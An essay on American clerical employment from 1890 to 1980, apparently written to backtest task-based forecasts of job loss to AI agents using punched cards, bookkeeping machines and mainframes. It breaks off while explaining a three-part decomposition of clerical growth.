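# Clerical automation since 1890 as a test of task-based forecasts of job loss to AI agents

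## Clerical work and how a task-based forecast is made

Clerical work consists of recording, copying, calculating, filing, sorting and passing on information. In 1910, about one in twenty American workers did this work. The share rose to one in ten by 1940 and one in eight by 1950 (Paschell and Willis, *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers*, 1958), then to one in five by 1980 (Hunt and Hunt, *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, 1986). Meanwhile, offices kept buying machines to save clerks' time. Punched cards, mainframe computers, word processors and personal computers each took over tasks that clerks had done.

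Many current forecasts of job loss concern AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Forecasters often list the tasks that people in an occupation do, judge which ones the technology can perform, and add up the results. This is called a task-based forecast. Forecasters applied this method to clerical work in the 1980s, and enough time has passed to compare their predictions with what happened. Researchers can also backtest a newer method by applying it to an earlier period and comparing its predictions with the outcome.

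### One insurance premium, around 1900 and around 1950

Life insurance is a useful industry for studying clerical work because it produced only information and documents. Yates (1993), in *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use*, lists what its offices did at the turn of the century. The holder of an ordinary policy generally paid once a year, by post or at the company's office. Before the due date, a clerk prepared and sent a notice with the name, address and amount. When the money arrived, clerks entered the payment, made out a receipt and calculated the agent's commission. Other clerks watched for missed payments, since the policyholder might let the policy lapse. The company also included the policy in its records by agent and by district, in its accounts, and in the statistics that state regulators required. Much of this work was copying the same facts from one record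 into another.

Cheaper "industrial" policies, which working families bought for as little as a dime a week, created even more paperwork. An agent collected the payments at the door each week, and a policyholder could miss any of the 52 due each year.

Before the Civil War, an office needed only a copyist, a bookkeeper, a messenger and a clerk. *Woman's Place Is at the Typewriter*, a history of American office work from 1870 to 1930, describes how larger firms then added file clerks, billing clerks, shipping clerks, stenographers and typists.

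By about 1950 insurers handled premiums through a more elaborate system. *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry*, a 1966 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes insurance offices before computers. Separate departments kept separate files for billing, loans, dividends, claims and commissions. One company had 14 files, each with some of the information about a single policy, and a change to the policy often meant altering an entry in every one. Clerks needed the loan and dividend files to calculate a premium bill, so three departments had to cooperate on it. Many of the clerks were young women straight from high school who stayed only a few years, and companies limited the disruption by training each of them for a small part of the work. Yates (1993), in *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry*, found that a few insurers had begun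 to print their premium bills from punched cards, but the American Prudential, among the largest, had not yet done so in 1947.

Five machines recur in this history. The punched-card tabulator, which Herman Hollerith developed for the 1890 census, was a set of devices: a punch recorded each fact as a hole in a card, a sorter grouped the cards by the digit in one column, and the tabulator counted the cards or added up the amounts on them. Early models could not print, so an operator copied the totals from dials. A bookkeeping machine added and subtracted while printing the entries on a ready-made form, which left a permanent record. The mainframe, a large central computer that insurers began to install in 1954, could run a whole sequence of steps, from finding the policy record to printing the bill, without a clerk's help between steps. A word processor stored typed text so that a typist could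 correct a page without retyping it, but a person still had to do the typing. The personal computer brought calculation, typing and record-keeping to the individual desk. In the sales figures that Hunt and Hunt use, machines of this class cost between $1,000 and $20,000, and a mainframe cost $250,000 or more.

### From a list of tasks to a number of jobs

A task-based forecast of what such a machine will do to employment has six steps.

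1. List the tasks. A task is one activity within a job, such as posting entries to a ledger or making out a premium notice.
2. Judge the exposure, *s*: the share of the occupation's working time that goes on tasks the technology could perform or speed up.
3. Estimate the labour saving, *g*: the fall in working time needed for a fixed amount of those tasks once the technology is in use.
4. Assume a level of diffusion, *d*: the share of workers or firms that use the technology at the date of the forecast.
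5. Assume a volume of work. *V* is the quantity of documents, transactions or records that offices handle at the end of the period, divided by the quantity at the start.
6. Work out the change for each occupation and add up the occupations.

If L0 is employment in an occupation at the start and L1 is employment at the end, the steps come together in one line:

L1/L0 = (1 − *s* × *g* × *d*) × *V*

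The bracket gives the labour that an average unit of work still needs. The technology can be applied to a fraction *s* of each hour and saves a fraction *g* of that time, but only a fraction *d* of the work benefits. Multiplying labour per unit by *V* gives total labour, assuming that hours per worker stay the same.

Suppose billing clerks spend 60% of their time on exposed tasks, the machine halves the time those tasks take, and half of all offices have it. Then *s* × *g* × *d* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15, and the average bill takes 15% less labour. If the number of bills grows by 30% in the same period, the number of billing clerks rises by 10.5% (0.85 × 1.3 = 1.105), even though every judgement about the machine was correct.

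Employment falls only when *V* is smaller than 1/(1 − *s* × *g* × *d*). In the example that threshold is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so the number of clerks falls if the volume of work grows by less than roughly 18%. Over ten years, that is about 1.6% a year, a modest rate for an expanding industry.

The same calculation can be done with real figures from life insurance. A government study that Yates cites found that between 1948 and 1953 the number of policies in force rose by a little over 24% and employment in the industry by almost 14%. Dividing 1.14 by 1.24 gives 0.92, so labour per policy fell by about 8% even though employment grew. The result is rough, because the employment figure includes sales staff and some policies require more paperwork than others. The period also ends before any insurance company had an electronic computer.

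Exposure is one of four numbers in the formula, and it says nothing about the other three. The table keeps it at 0.6 throughout.

| Exposure *s* | Labour saving *g* | Diffusion *d* | Volume *V* | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | +25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +10.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −9% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −43% |

The other three are also hard to fill in. A machine can save a great deal of labour on one task but only a modest amount over a whole job. Paschell and Willis report a government office's estimate that a large computer could do in about half an hour the calculations that would take a person with a desk calculator a year. For that task *g* is practically 1. But if a clerk spends a tenth of the day calculating, the machine can save at most a tenth of the clerk's time. Some of that saving may also not reduce the payroll. Hunt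 and Hunt expected part of it to be lost to slack time, or to tasks that firms cannot divide neatly enough to cut a whole worker.

Estimates of diffusion depend heavily on what the forecaster counts. In March 1963, 253 of the 410 insurance companies in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey (62%) had computers, and those companies employed 94% of the office staff. But the median company with a computer used it for only nine of the 22 kinds of data processing listed in the survey, though not every company had a use for all 22. A forecaster who set *d* at 0.94 based on the staffing figure would have overstated how much of the work computers had taken over.

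The volume of work is the hardest of all, because the technology itself can alter it. When a bill or a report becomes cheaper to produce, offices may order more of them. Suppose the price of office work falls in proportion to the labour in it, and write *e* for the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If nothing else affects demand, *V* equals (1 − *s* × *g* × *d*) to the power −*e*, and the formula reduces to

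L1/L0 = (1 − *s* × *g* × *d*) to the power (1 − *e*)

With the 15% saving from the example, employment falls by about 8% if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by about 8% if *e* is 1.5. Whether the forecast shows a loss or a gain therefore depends on *e*, which a list of tasks does not include. Hunt and Hunt thought demand for office output was highly elastic, judging by its growth over the previous 25 years, but they knew of no formal estimate. That growth also reflected rising incomes and a larger economy, which would have raised *V* even without computers.

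They also pointed out that the volume of work depends partly on standards. Many organisations that bought word processors stopped tolerating typing errors in routine letters. Such an office may send the same number of letters as before and spend some of the saved time correcting them.

Even a correct L1/L0 does not give the number of people who lose their jobs. If clerks leave voluntarily faster than the need for them declines, an employer can employ fewer clerks without dismissing anyone.

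A forecast needs separate scores for ranking (which occupations shrink most), size (by how much) and timing (when), because it can be right on one and badly wrong on another. Exposure scores bear most directly on ranking, but even there they can mislead. If *g* and *d* are both 0.5, employment grows by 10.5% in an occupation with an exposure of 0.6 and a 30% increase in the volume of work, but falls by 5% in one with an exposure of 0.2 and no increase. Forecasting size requires all four numbers. Timing depends above all on how quickly *d* rises and whether *V* grows fast enough to offset the rise. The second and third rows of the table differ only in diffusion, and employment goes from a gain of 10.5% to a loss of 9%.

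### Who counts as a clerk

Scoring a forecast also requires a count of clerks, and official definitions are broader than the everyday idea of an office worker. The 1980 census counted 16.9 million people in "administrative support occupations", its new name for clerical work. They included 4.7 million secretaries, stenographers and typists, and 2.3 million bookkeepers and others who processed financial records. The category also included 495,000 bank tellers, 257,000 mail carriers, 207,000 teachers' aides and 41,000 meter readers. It excluded cashiers, whom Hunt and Hunt include among the clerical occupations whose longer history they trace. The term "office workers" can cover far more people. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) estimated that about 45 million Americans worked in offices, including managers and professionals.

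Hunt and Hunt give several reasons to distrust comparisons between years. People tend to upgrade their own titles, so household surveys show more accountants, relative to bookkeepers, than employers report. Estimates for small occupations have large sampling errors. Replacing one full-time clerk with two half-time clerks raises the count by one.

Two further problems do more harm to a test of forecasts because new technology itself causes them. First, job titles change with the equipment. The number of stenographers fell for years while the amount of dictation apparently grew, because executives began dictating into machines and secretaries or transcription operators typed up the recordings. A forecaster who predicted the end of the stenographer would score well on ranking, yet much of the work had moved to people with other titles. Second, statisticians revise their categories. They first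 classed word processor operators as typists, but in 1982 they grouped them with keypunch operators in the Current Population Survey, the government's regular survey of households, and that change alone lowered the count of typists.

Larger revisions break the series. In 1971 the survey adopted the definitions of the 1970 census, which made clerical employment appear to fall that year when it had not. The 1980 census reorganised occupations so thoroughly that Hunt and Hunt judged its figures almost totally incompatible with earlier ones, and the survey adopted the new classification in 1983.

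No single series covers the whole history, so each period has its own. The figures for 1910 to 1950 are the census shares in Paschell and Willis. Those for 1950 to 1980 are census counts that Hunt and Hunt converted, as nearly as they could, to 1970 definitions. The Current Population Survey gives consistent yearly figures from 1972 to 1982. Counts from 1983 onward follow the 1980 classification and its successors, so a rise or fall between 1982 and 1983 can be evidence about technology only if both years have been converted to the same definitions.

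## How punched cards and bookkeeping machines divided clerical work, 1890 to 1950

The US census was the first large user of punched cards. Clerks did not finish the final tables of the 1880 census until 1887, according to the Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*, and in 1888 the census authorities held a contest to find a faster method. Three contestants, including Herman Hollerith, processed the 1880 returns from four areas of St Louis. They had to capture the data, which Hollerith did by punching it into cards, and then prepare it for tabulation by age, race and other categories.

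*The Hollerith Machine*, from the Census Bureau, reports that Hollerith captured the data in 72.5 hours and prepared it in 5.5. The best times of his two rivals were 100.5 and 44.5 hours, so he saved 28% on the first stage and 88% on the second. The whole job took him 78 hours, compared with 145 for the best rival times combined, a labour saving, *g*, of about 46%.

Punching took 93% of Hollerith's hours in the contest and remained the slow step. A census clerk could punch about 500 cards a day by guiding a stylus over a template. According to the Bureau's page, an experienced tabulator clerk could process 80 cards a minute. That seems high, since the clerk had to open and close the press by hand for every card, but even at a tenth of that speed one tabulator could count the daily output of seven or eight punching clerks.

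The Census Office finished the 1890 count months ahead of schedule and far under budget. Accounts disagree about how much time the machines saved over the whole census, partly because some stop counting at the first population total and others at the last published tables. The contest is better evidence of the time saved, since all three contestants worked on the same records, though it leaves out the cost of the equipment. Hollerith rented out his machines and raised the rent so steeply for the 1900 census that the Bureau later developed its own.

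### What clerks stopped doing and what they started doing

Life insurers met the same exchange of old tasks for new ones at every step. The table draws on Yates.

| Step | Manual task it replaced | Task it created |
|---|---|---|
| Punching | Writing each record on a card | Punching each record, often twice, and checking one card against the other |
| Sorting | Sorting written cards by hand | Running the cards through a sorter, one column at a time |
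| Counting and adding | Tallying cards and adding up amounts | Setting up the machine for each job and copying totals from its dials |
| Printing numbers | Writing or typing lists from sorted cards | Preparing forms and, on some models, inserting extra cards to make the machine stop for a total |
| Printing names | Typing names, or stamping them from metal plates | Coding each name in 15 to 18 columns of holes |

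Slow sorting was the first obstacle to insurers' use of punched cards. The American Prudential, which had more than a million policies, tried a Hollerith system in 1891. The system's sorter was a box with two dozen lids. One lid sprang open for each card, and the operator dropped the card in and closed the lid. This was so slow that many users instead sorted by pushing a knitting needle through the holes in a stack of cards.

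John K. Gore, the Prudential's actuary, designed a replacement, and his brother-in-law built it. From 1895 it sorted 250 cards a minute. It had no tabulator, so the company had to count the cards and add up the amounts in some other way, and Gore evidently accepted that limitation. Hollerith did not introduce a separate sorter of the same speed until late 1901. The Prudential's cards did not fit Hollerith's equipment, and the company kept some Gore machines until the 1930s, long after better ones were available.

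Setting up a tabulator could use up the time it saved. Travellers Insurance Company paid an outside firm to tabulate its accident statistics for 1896, and its actuary told Hollerith that wiring the machine for so many subdivisions had cancelled the whole advantage of rapid counting. Travellers kept the punched cards but went back to knitting needles and adding machines to process them. Later tabulators had a plugboard, which made switching between jobs much quicker.

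By 1909 New York Life was ready to convert its mortality studies to punched cards. It expected savings in clerks' wages to cover the cost of conversion in three to five years, even though every record had to be punched twice. Two operators worked independently, on cards of different colours, and someone then held each pair up to the light to look for mismatched holes. In 1917 Hollerith's successors introduced a verifier, which removed the need for the second card and the inspection but still required a second operator. At Phoenix Mutual, which by about 1910 used punched cards for new policies, deferred premiums and several other purposes, the labour saving was less clear. Some cards used for such purposes only put written records into punched form, and some added a step that the old routine had not needed.

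All of this was analysis of records that clerks had already made by hand. The printing tabulator, which Hollerith's competitor James Powers offered for rent by 1915, could produce records itself. Staff sorted the cards by district and agent and loaded a pre-printed form, and the machine listed every policy that each agent serviced, with totals. Previously, someone had written or typed the list. In the early 1920s Hollerith's old company, which became IBM in 1924, responded with a machine that printed a total whenever the number in a chosen field changed, so operators no longer had to insert special cards to mark the end of each group.

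Tabulators were next adapted to print names. Britain's Prudential, a separate company from the American one, funded a tabulator that could print the whole alphabet, and by 1923 used it to produce registers for its 24 million industrial policies. IBM's version followed in 1931. Bills also needed addresses, but IBM had no tabulator that could print three address lines from a single card until 1941. When an industry association surveyed 95 life insurers in 1938, only two used a tabulator to put the policyholder's details on premium notices, while 79 used addressing machines, which stamped names from metal plates, and 14 used typewriters.

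In 1916, 22 years earlier, the inventor J. Royden Peirce had proposed to automate the entire sequence. He offered Metropolitan Life machines that would do away with all handwork in recording policies, sending notices and preparing data for the actuaries, in "one continuous automatic mechanical cycle". By 1926 Metropolitan had paid more than $1 million towards the work, and its investigators found that no customer of Peirce's had a complete installation. Peirce was right about which tasks a machine could do, but a forecast that set the diffusion term, *d*, from his proposal would have been wrong by decades.

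### Machine operators and accountants

Bookkeepers had once been the elite of the office. *Women's Occupations Through Seven Decades* (Hooks 1947), a study for the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, describes how their work became more specialised as firms grew, managers wanted to know their costs and profits more exactly, and the income tax required more records. Machine operators took over posting and adding up the entries, while accountants took the more skilled work of setting up and interpreting the accounts. *The Changing Genderization of Bookkeeping in the United States, 1870–1930* (Wootton and Kemmerer 1996) argues that the change in who kept the books can be understood only alongside the rise of accounting as a separate occupation.

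The new division of labour changed whom offices hired. In Hooks's combined category of bookkeepers, accountants and cashiers, women's share rose from about 2% in 1870 to 52% in 1930. Rotella's *The Transformation of the American Office* (1981) found that the shift towards women closely matched the timing of new machines and subdivided work. Rotella attributes the shift to clerical jobs needing less firm-specific skill (knowledge useful only at one employer). A firm that spent years teaching a clerk its own system lost that investment when the clerk left, but it lost much less when a typist or machine operator left, because another could do the same work almost at once. Employers who expected women to leave when they married therefore had less reason to refuse to hire them.

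Larger firms were subdividing work and buying machines at the same time, so timing alone cannot show whether the machines caused the division of clerical work. Sharon Hartman Strom's history of bookkeeping from 1910 to 1950, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987), gives equal weight to the machines and to the reorganisation of work. Strom found that bookkeepers grew in number and became mostly female, while their work became more closely tied to machines and their chances of advancement narrowed. Employers' beliefs also influenced the division of work. In Britain, eight associations of clerks, officials and teachers reported in *The Effect of Mechanisation on the Salaries, Status, and Promotion Prospects* that employers generally thought women more suitable than men for machine work.

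The Women's Bureau began a survey of offices in the autumn of 1930. Its investigators took age, pay and occupation from personnel records and asked company officials how office machines had affected staffing. The first results, published in *Women Office Workers in Philadelphia* (1932), cover 6,057 women in 44 insurers, public utilities, publishers, banks and investment houses. Only 11.2% of the women mainly operated machines other than typewriters. Banks employed 15.7% of all the women but 39.6% of these machine operators.

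Among these women, 341 kept books or made out bills by machine and 95 kept books by hand. The contrast is weak evidence of how far machines had displaced hand bookkeepers, although the Women's Bureau treated it as a sign of this. The survey left out men, so it missed any man who still kept a ledger by hand, and it had no earlier count for comparison.

In interviews, officials at the firms reported a few dismissals but said they usually moved the women they no longer needed to other work. They also repeatedly mentioned saving labour, so the Bureau concluded that firms had almost certainly added fewer staff than they otherwise would have.

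The pay records fit Strom's account of narrower prospects only loosely. Hand bookkeepers earned a median of $103 a month, compared with $98 for operators of bookkeeping and billing machines and $93 for operators of tabulators and key punches. No bookkeeping-machine operator earned as much as $160. Some hand bookkeepers earned more, but only two of the 95 reached $200. Secretaries had a median of $141 and supervisors $151, so a woman who wanted higher pay generally had to leave the machines.

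### A forecast made in 1900 or 1920

The counts below come from Hooks, who adjusted earlier censuses to the 1940 classification. Hooks gives the number of women in each group and their share of it, and each total is that number divided by that share.

| Census | Stenographers, typists, secretaries and other office clerks | Women's share | Bookkeepers, accountants and cashiers | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
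| 1890 | 219,000 | 21% | 161,000 | 17% |
| 1900 | 356,000 | 29% | 257,000 | 29% |
| 1910 | 1,034,000 | 37% | 491,000 | 39% |
| 1920 | 2,094,000 | 50% | 742,000 | 49% |
| 1930 | 2,793,000 | 53% | 939,000 | 52% |
| 1940 | 3,444,000 | 54% | 931,000 | 51% |

The first column includes shipping clerks and office machine operators. Some of the figures for 1890 and 1900 are estimates, and the 1940 figures include clerks who were looking for work. The series ends in 1940, but the census share given earlier for 1950, one worker in eight, shows that clerical work kept growing faster than the workforce.

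A forecaster in 1900 might have judged that clerks spent 60% of their time copying, sorting, counting and adding, that machines would halve the time those tasks took, and that every office would have the machines by 1940. These figures are invented and set high, given how few insurers printed their bills from cards in 1938. With them, *s* × *g* × *d* is 0.3, so an average unit of work would need 30% less labour. If the forecaster assumed that the volume of work stayed the same, clerical employment would fall by 30%. If the forecaster assumed that the volume of work grew in line with population, which rose by about 73% over those forty years, employment would rise by 21%. Employment in the two groups in the table actually grew from about 614,000 to 4.4 million, roughly sevenfold.

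The same assumptions give a smaller error when applied from 1920, but they still predict a fall in the number of clerks when it in fact rose. Population grew by about 25% between 1920 and 1940, so the forecast is a 13% fall, while the actual rise was 54%. Even if a fifth of the clerks counted in 1940 had no job, the number at work would have been well above the 1920 count.

Both forecasts failed at the fifth step, the volume of work. Better judgements about the machines would not have corrected them. Even if the machines had saved no labour, tying volume to population would have predicted employment growth of only 73% from 1900 and 25% from 1920. With a 30% labour saving, *V* has to be about 10 for the first period and 2.2 for the second to match the recorded growth. The fourth step would probably have been wrong too, in the opposite direction, because a forecaster who believed inventors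 like Peirce would have expected the machines too early. A task list drawn up in 1900 would also have missed most of the punching, checking and machine-minding that clerks did later.

The task-based method does better at ranking occupations. Bookkeeping consisted largely of posting and adding, and by 1920 there were machines for both. Between 1920 and 1940 the number of bookkeepers, accountants and cashiers grew by 25%, while the number of other clerks grew by 64%. Job titles distort this comparison slightly, because the census counted people who ran bookkeeping machines as office machine operators. But there were only about 64,000 office machine operators in 1940, and moving all of them into the bookkeeping group would raise its growth only to 34%. The fall of about 8,000 in the number of bookkeepers after 1930 is less reliable evidence, because machine operators increased by about 28,000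 that decade and the Depression put many clerks out of work. A forecaster who thought the dictating machine a greater threat than the bookkeeping machine would also have got the ranking wrong.

### Where the extra work came from

Many explanations of the growth in *V* treat the machines as a minor cause. On this view, corporations replaced smaller firms and had to coordinate their scattered activities, governments asked for more records, and offices bought machines to handle the extra work. Hooks tends toward this view, describing the typewriter and its successors as a response to the growing needs of business.

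The dates support this view, at least for punched cards. The number of clerks grew fastest between 1900 and 1910, by about 150%, though the exact rate is uncertain because the 1900 figure includes estimates. Hardly any businesses had tabulators then. In 1913 Hollerith's old company took in roughly $950,000, or about 60 cents for every clerk in the country. Typewriters and adding machines were far more common and may have contributed more.

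American insurers had to value their policies and calculate reserves for each state, whereas British insurers made a single annual valuation and, as Yates reports, mostly did without mortality studies of their own. Britain's Prudential ran an enormous business by hand well into the twentieth century. It turned to punched cards after a 1911 law set up health insurance for the working class and the government asked insurers to administer it, which created work that the company rented machines to handle.

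In Ohio, a little over half of the growth in clerical employment from 1914 to 1929 came from growth in total employment. *Bookkeepers, Stenographers and Office Clerks in Ohio, 1914 to 1929* (Maher, 1932) used the returns that employers had to send to the state. In those returns, total employment rose by 99% and clerical employment by 186%, from 58,889 to 168,127. If clerks had remained the same proportion of all employees, their number would have reached about 117,000. The rest of the increase came from a rise in the proportion of clerks, from 9.2% to 13.1%. This split is approximate because the rules on which small firms had to report changed twice in those years.

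Larger firms and new record-keeping rules could explain that rising proportion, but so could cheaper records. The evidence that cheaper records contributed is mostly anecdotal. New York Life's actuary said that punched cards had attracted many companies by allowing more detailed mortality studies, as well as by saving money and time. Hooks, who gave more weight to business needs, also noted that machines made possible accounting work that would have cost too much by hand.

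Both explanations affect the forecast in the same way, through *V*, but they have different implications for later machines. If offices produced more records because records had become cheaper, another labour-saving machine might also create extra work. If the work came from corporate growth and legislation, clerks owed their jobs to a coincidence of timing that might not recur. The British case and the growth before 1910 suggest that the second explanation mattered more in the early decades. By the 1920s both probably contributed, and the surveys of the time included no question about how many records offices would have kept without the machines.

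## How clerical work grew while computers saved labour, 1950 to 1980

In 1954 General Electric became the first American company to install a computer mainly for office work. It put its payroll on a Univac and claimed that the computer could pay for itself by working two hours a day on the wages of 5,000 employees. Payroll suited a computer because staff repeated the same calculation every week for the whole workforce, and tax, overtime, union dues and pension contributions made it slow to do by hand.

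Billing had similar advantages. Paschell and Willis describe how gas, electricity and telephone companies used computers to produce monthly bills for many thousands of customers. The system printed each customer's name and address, listed each item, calculated the cost, added taxes and produced a total.

Punched-card machines already did part of this work at many large firms. The National Office Management Association surveyed employers in 1957 and found that payroll and inventory were among the three most common uses of punched cards. Payroll and inventory were also the leading office uses of large computers. A forecaster who compared a computer with a clerk at a desk would therefore have counted some savings that punched-card machines had already made.

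### Two insurers with the same computer

Life insurers considered several uses for computers before they settled on premium billing, which had enough volume to keep a computer busy. Yates describes a committee that the Society of Actuaries set up in 1948 to study the new machines. Its members began with their own speciality, mortality studies, but found too little of that work to occupy a computer. They also considered storing every policy record electronically, but a clerk who wanted one record would have had to wait while the machine read through the tape to find it.

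The committee's plan replaced ten cards and files with three cards for each policy. Much of the expected gain came from this consolidation, which a company could have made without a computer. The committee did not yet trust magnetic tape as the only record, so one of the three cards was a typed history of payments that a clerk could read.

Metropolitan Life and Franklin Life both received Univacs in 1954 but used them very differently. Metropolitan, the largest insurer in the world, began with financial statistics and studies of its claims experience, because delays in that work would not affect policyholders and the company wanted to test the machine before using it for billing. It bought two more computers in 1956 and assigned one to premium billing.

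Franklin had about 1% as many policies and could justify the cost only by using the computer for many jobs at once. It merged 12 files into two, a master file and an address file, and used them to run its premium billing, premium accounting, dividends and agents' commissions. Judged by their tasks alone, the two companies would have looked much the same in how exposed they were to automation. How much clerical work each moved to the computer depended on how far it was willing and able to reorganise.

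### The work that remained and the work that was new

Clerks still had to punch information onto cards, often twice, to get it into the computer. One insurance company spent $12 million preparing its files. Paper records contained many errors and inconsistencies, which staff had to correct before a program could use them. At most installations keypunch operators outnumbered the programmers, analysts, machine operators and managers combined.

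Early computers were also poor at some tasks that clerks and older machines did easily. General Electric found it cheaper to have three clerks sort the printed paycheques than to use hours of computer time. Looking up one record on tape was so slow that offices instead printed reports for clerks to consult, in books that were sometimes heavy enough to need a handcart.

Paschell and Willis list the new jobs at a large computer installation. A console operator ran the computer, and other operators ran its printers and card readers. A tape librarian issued and catalogued the reels, and a coding clerk translated the programmer's instructions into machine code. Most companies also kept the old routine running in parallel with the computer for several months, and some did so for a year or more.

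Even after switching to computers, an insurance company needed clerks to number, type and file its policies, check that work, change policyholders' addresses and keep records of medical examinations. Companies had often bought computers expecting to eliminate all or most of the clerks in the affected department. Later studies found that the actual reduction was between zero and 25%, because the work was much less routine than planners had assumed.

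In the forecasting formula, *s* × *g* could be at most a quarter in those departments, and it would be lower for a whole company. Insurers mostly used the saving to hire fewer people. Yates cites a Labor Department finding that the growth of office staff in insurance companies with computers slowed from 4.2% to 2.4% a year between 1954 and 1964. Over ten years, the first rate would increase staff by 51% and the second by 27%. The slowdown is consistent with computers saving labour, but slower growth in business would have had the same effect.

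### What people expected in the 1950s

Some early predictions were sweeping. In 1947 Edmund Berkeley, a methods analyst at the American Prudential, told the Actuarial Society of America that computers would "reduce materially the present clerical work" in life insurance. In 1951 the head of Shell Oil's methods department wrote that electronic transmission might eliminate paperwork. Business magazines discussed automatic factories and mass unemployment as serious possibilities.

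Paschell and Willis, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1958, found little evidence yet to support fears that computers would displace a large part of the clerical workforce. The country had more than nine million clerks and only about 1,000 medium and large computer systems. They expected computers to slow the growth of clerical employment without reversing it, and they thought the effects would stay small for several years because companies took a long time to choose, install and test a system.

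They thought computers were most likely to affect clerks who sorted and filed records or who operated adding, calculating, bookkeeping and billing machines. They considered secretaries, receptionists, claim clerks and bill collectors the safest, because those jobs required judgement or contact with people. They also expected stenographers to be safe, because dictating machines had been available for years, yet the occupation was still growing.

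Paschell and Willis also thought the proportion of women in clerical work might fall. They expected companies to hire more men, because companies were likely to run their expensive computers in shifts, sometimes around the clock. They also expected fewer part-time jobs, most of which women held.

### What happened to the number of clerks

By 1980 clerks made up one in five American workers, about twice their share in 1940. The counts below, in thousands, are census figures that Hunt and Hunt converted to 1970 definitions. The 1980 total is higher than the 16.9 million in the census's own clerical category, mainly because the 1970 definitions include cashiers.

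| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | Change, 1960–1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | 6,876 | 9,575 | 13,856 | 19,119 | +100% |
| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | 1,496 | 2,370 | 4,054 | 4,949 | +109% |
| Stenographers alone | 429 | 283 | 136 | 92 | −68% |
| Bookkeepers | 744 | 973 | 1,633 | 1,804 | +85% |
| Cashiers | 252 | 510 | 885 | 1,654 | +224% |
| Receptionists | 78 | 164 | 324 | 537 | +227% |
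| Bank tellers | 67 | 139 | 265 | 476 | +241% |
| Computer and peripheral equipment operators | 1 | 2 | 125 | 392 | about 190-fold |
| Keypunch operators | 75 | 169 | 290 | 382 | +126% |
| File clerks | 118 | 152 | 383 | 316 | +108% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 66 | 113 | 166 | 218 | +93% |
| Billing clerks | 32 | 45 | 113 | 118 | +161% |
| Telephone operators | 363 | 374 | 434 | 315 | −16% |
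| Bookkeeping and billing machine operators | 27 | 54 | 67 | 37 | −31% |
| Calculating machine operators | 19 | 39 | 37 | 18 | −54% |
| Tabulating machine operators | 10 | 27 | 9 | 3 | −88% |

Some of these changes are implausibly large. The converted counts show nine times as many typists in 1960 as in 1950, probably because of how people reported their jobs or how the census coded them. The table therefore combines typists with secretaries and stenographers. A category for clerks who gave no specific title shrank from 1.6 million to 0.9 million in the 1960s, then grew to 1.9 million in the 1970s. The named occupations therefore probably grew less in the 1960s and more in the 1970s than the table shows.

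The total for clerical employment is more reliable, and it rose by 39% in the 1950s, 45% in the 1960s and 38% in the 1970s. Growth was fastest in the 1960s, when business computers became common. American customers bought about 57,000 mainframes between 1960 and 1969, according to the industry sales figures that Hunt and Hunt use.

The slowdown that Paschell and Willis expected is hard to find in the number of clerks, but it is visible in clerks' share of all workers, which rose by 2.8 percentage points in the 1950s, 3.3 in the 1960s and only 1.5 in the 1970s. Paschell and Willis gave no figures or dates, so their forecast was right about the direction of change but cannot be scored on its size.

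Their prediction about women was wrong. Women made up just over 60% of clerical workers in 1950 and nearly 80% in 1980.

The forecasts ranked occupations fairly well. The number of people who operated calculating, bookkeeping and billing machines fell after 1960, while the numbers of secretaries, receptionists, bill collectors and insurance claims staff all grew faster than the number of clerks overall. Including tabulating machine operators, there were about 120,000 machine operators in 1960 and 58,000 in 1980. This loss of about 61,000 jobs was tiny compared with the growth in total clerical employment, which rose by 9.5 million over the same period.

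File clerks did not fit the forecast. Their number more than doubled in the 1960s and then fell by 17% in the 1970s, so a prediction of decline would have looked badly wrong in 1970 and better in 1980. Part of that reversal may be due to changes in the number of clerks without a specific title.

The forecast for stenographers also failed. Their number had fallen by two-thirds before personal computers were common, so neither those computers nor the internet can explain the decline. The more likely cause was the dictating machine, which Paschell and Willis had dismissed because it was already familiar. *Automation report from 1958*, a post about the bulletin on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, however, treats the passage on secretaries and stenographers as a failure to foresee the personal computer and the internet.

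An exposure score based on the first uses of business computers would have had mixed success in predicting which clerical jobs grew slowly. Payroll and billing were the obvious targets, yet payroll clerks increased in number almost as fast as clerks in general, and billing clerks much faster. The number of bookkeepers grew more slowly than average, as the score would have predicted, but still rose by 85%.

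Suppose the invented forecaster from the punched-card period repeats the exercise in 1960 and again expects labour per unit of work to fall by 30% over the period. If the volume of work grows in line with total employment, which rose by 51%, the number of clerks should rise by 6%, but it actually doubled. With a 30% saving, the volume of work, *V*, would have had to reach about 2.9 times its starting level to produce that increase.

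New computing jobs explain little of the increase in clerical work. The number of computer and keypunch operators grew by about 700,000 between 1950 and 1980, which is 6% of the additional clerks. Even that may be too high, since the government's annual household survey shows no growth in keypunching between 1972 and 1981. Hunt and Hunt observed that most of the fast-growing clerical occupations had no particular connection with new technology, while the shrinking ones often did. A forecaster who starts from what a machine can do will therefore find the shrinking occupations much more easily than the growing ones.

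### Dividing the growth into three parts

To find out where the extra clerks came from, Hunt and Hunt divided the change in their number into three parts. The calculation uses the staffing ratio, which is the share of an industry's employees who are clerks. Write *a* for an industry's staffing ratio and *N* for its total employment, with 0 for the first year and 1 for the last, and write *G* for the growth of employment in the whole economy. For each industry the three parts are:

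- **Overall growth:** *a*0 × *N*0 × *G*. This is the number of clerks the industry would have added if it had grown at the same rate as the economy and kept its staffing ratio.
- **Industry growth:** *a*0 × (*N*1 − *N*0 × (1 + *G*)). This is the additional number due to the industry growing faster than the economy, and it is negative if the industry grew more slowly.
- **Staffing ratio:** (*a*1 − *a*0) × *N*1. This is the number due to clerks becoming a larger or smaller share of the industry's employees.

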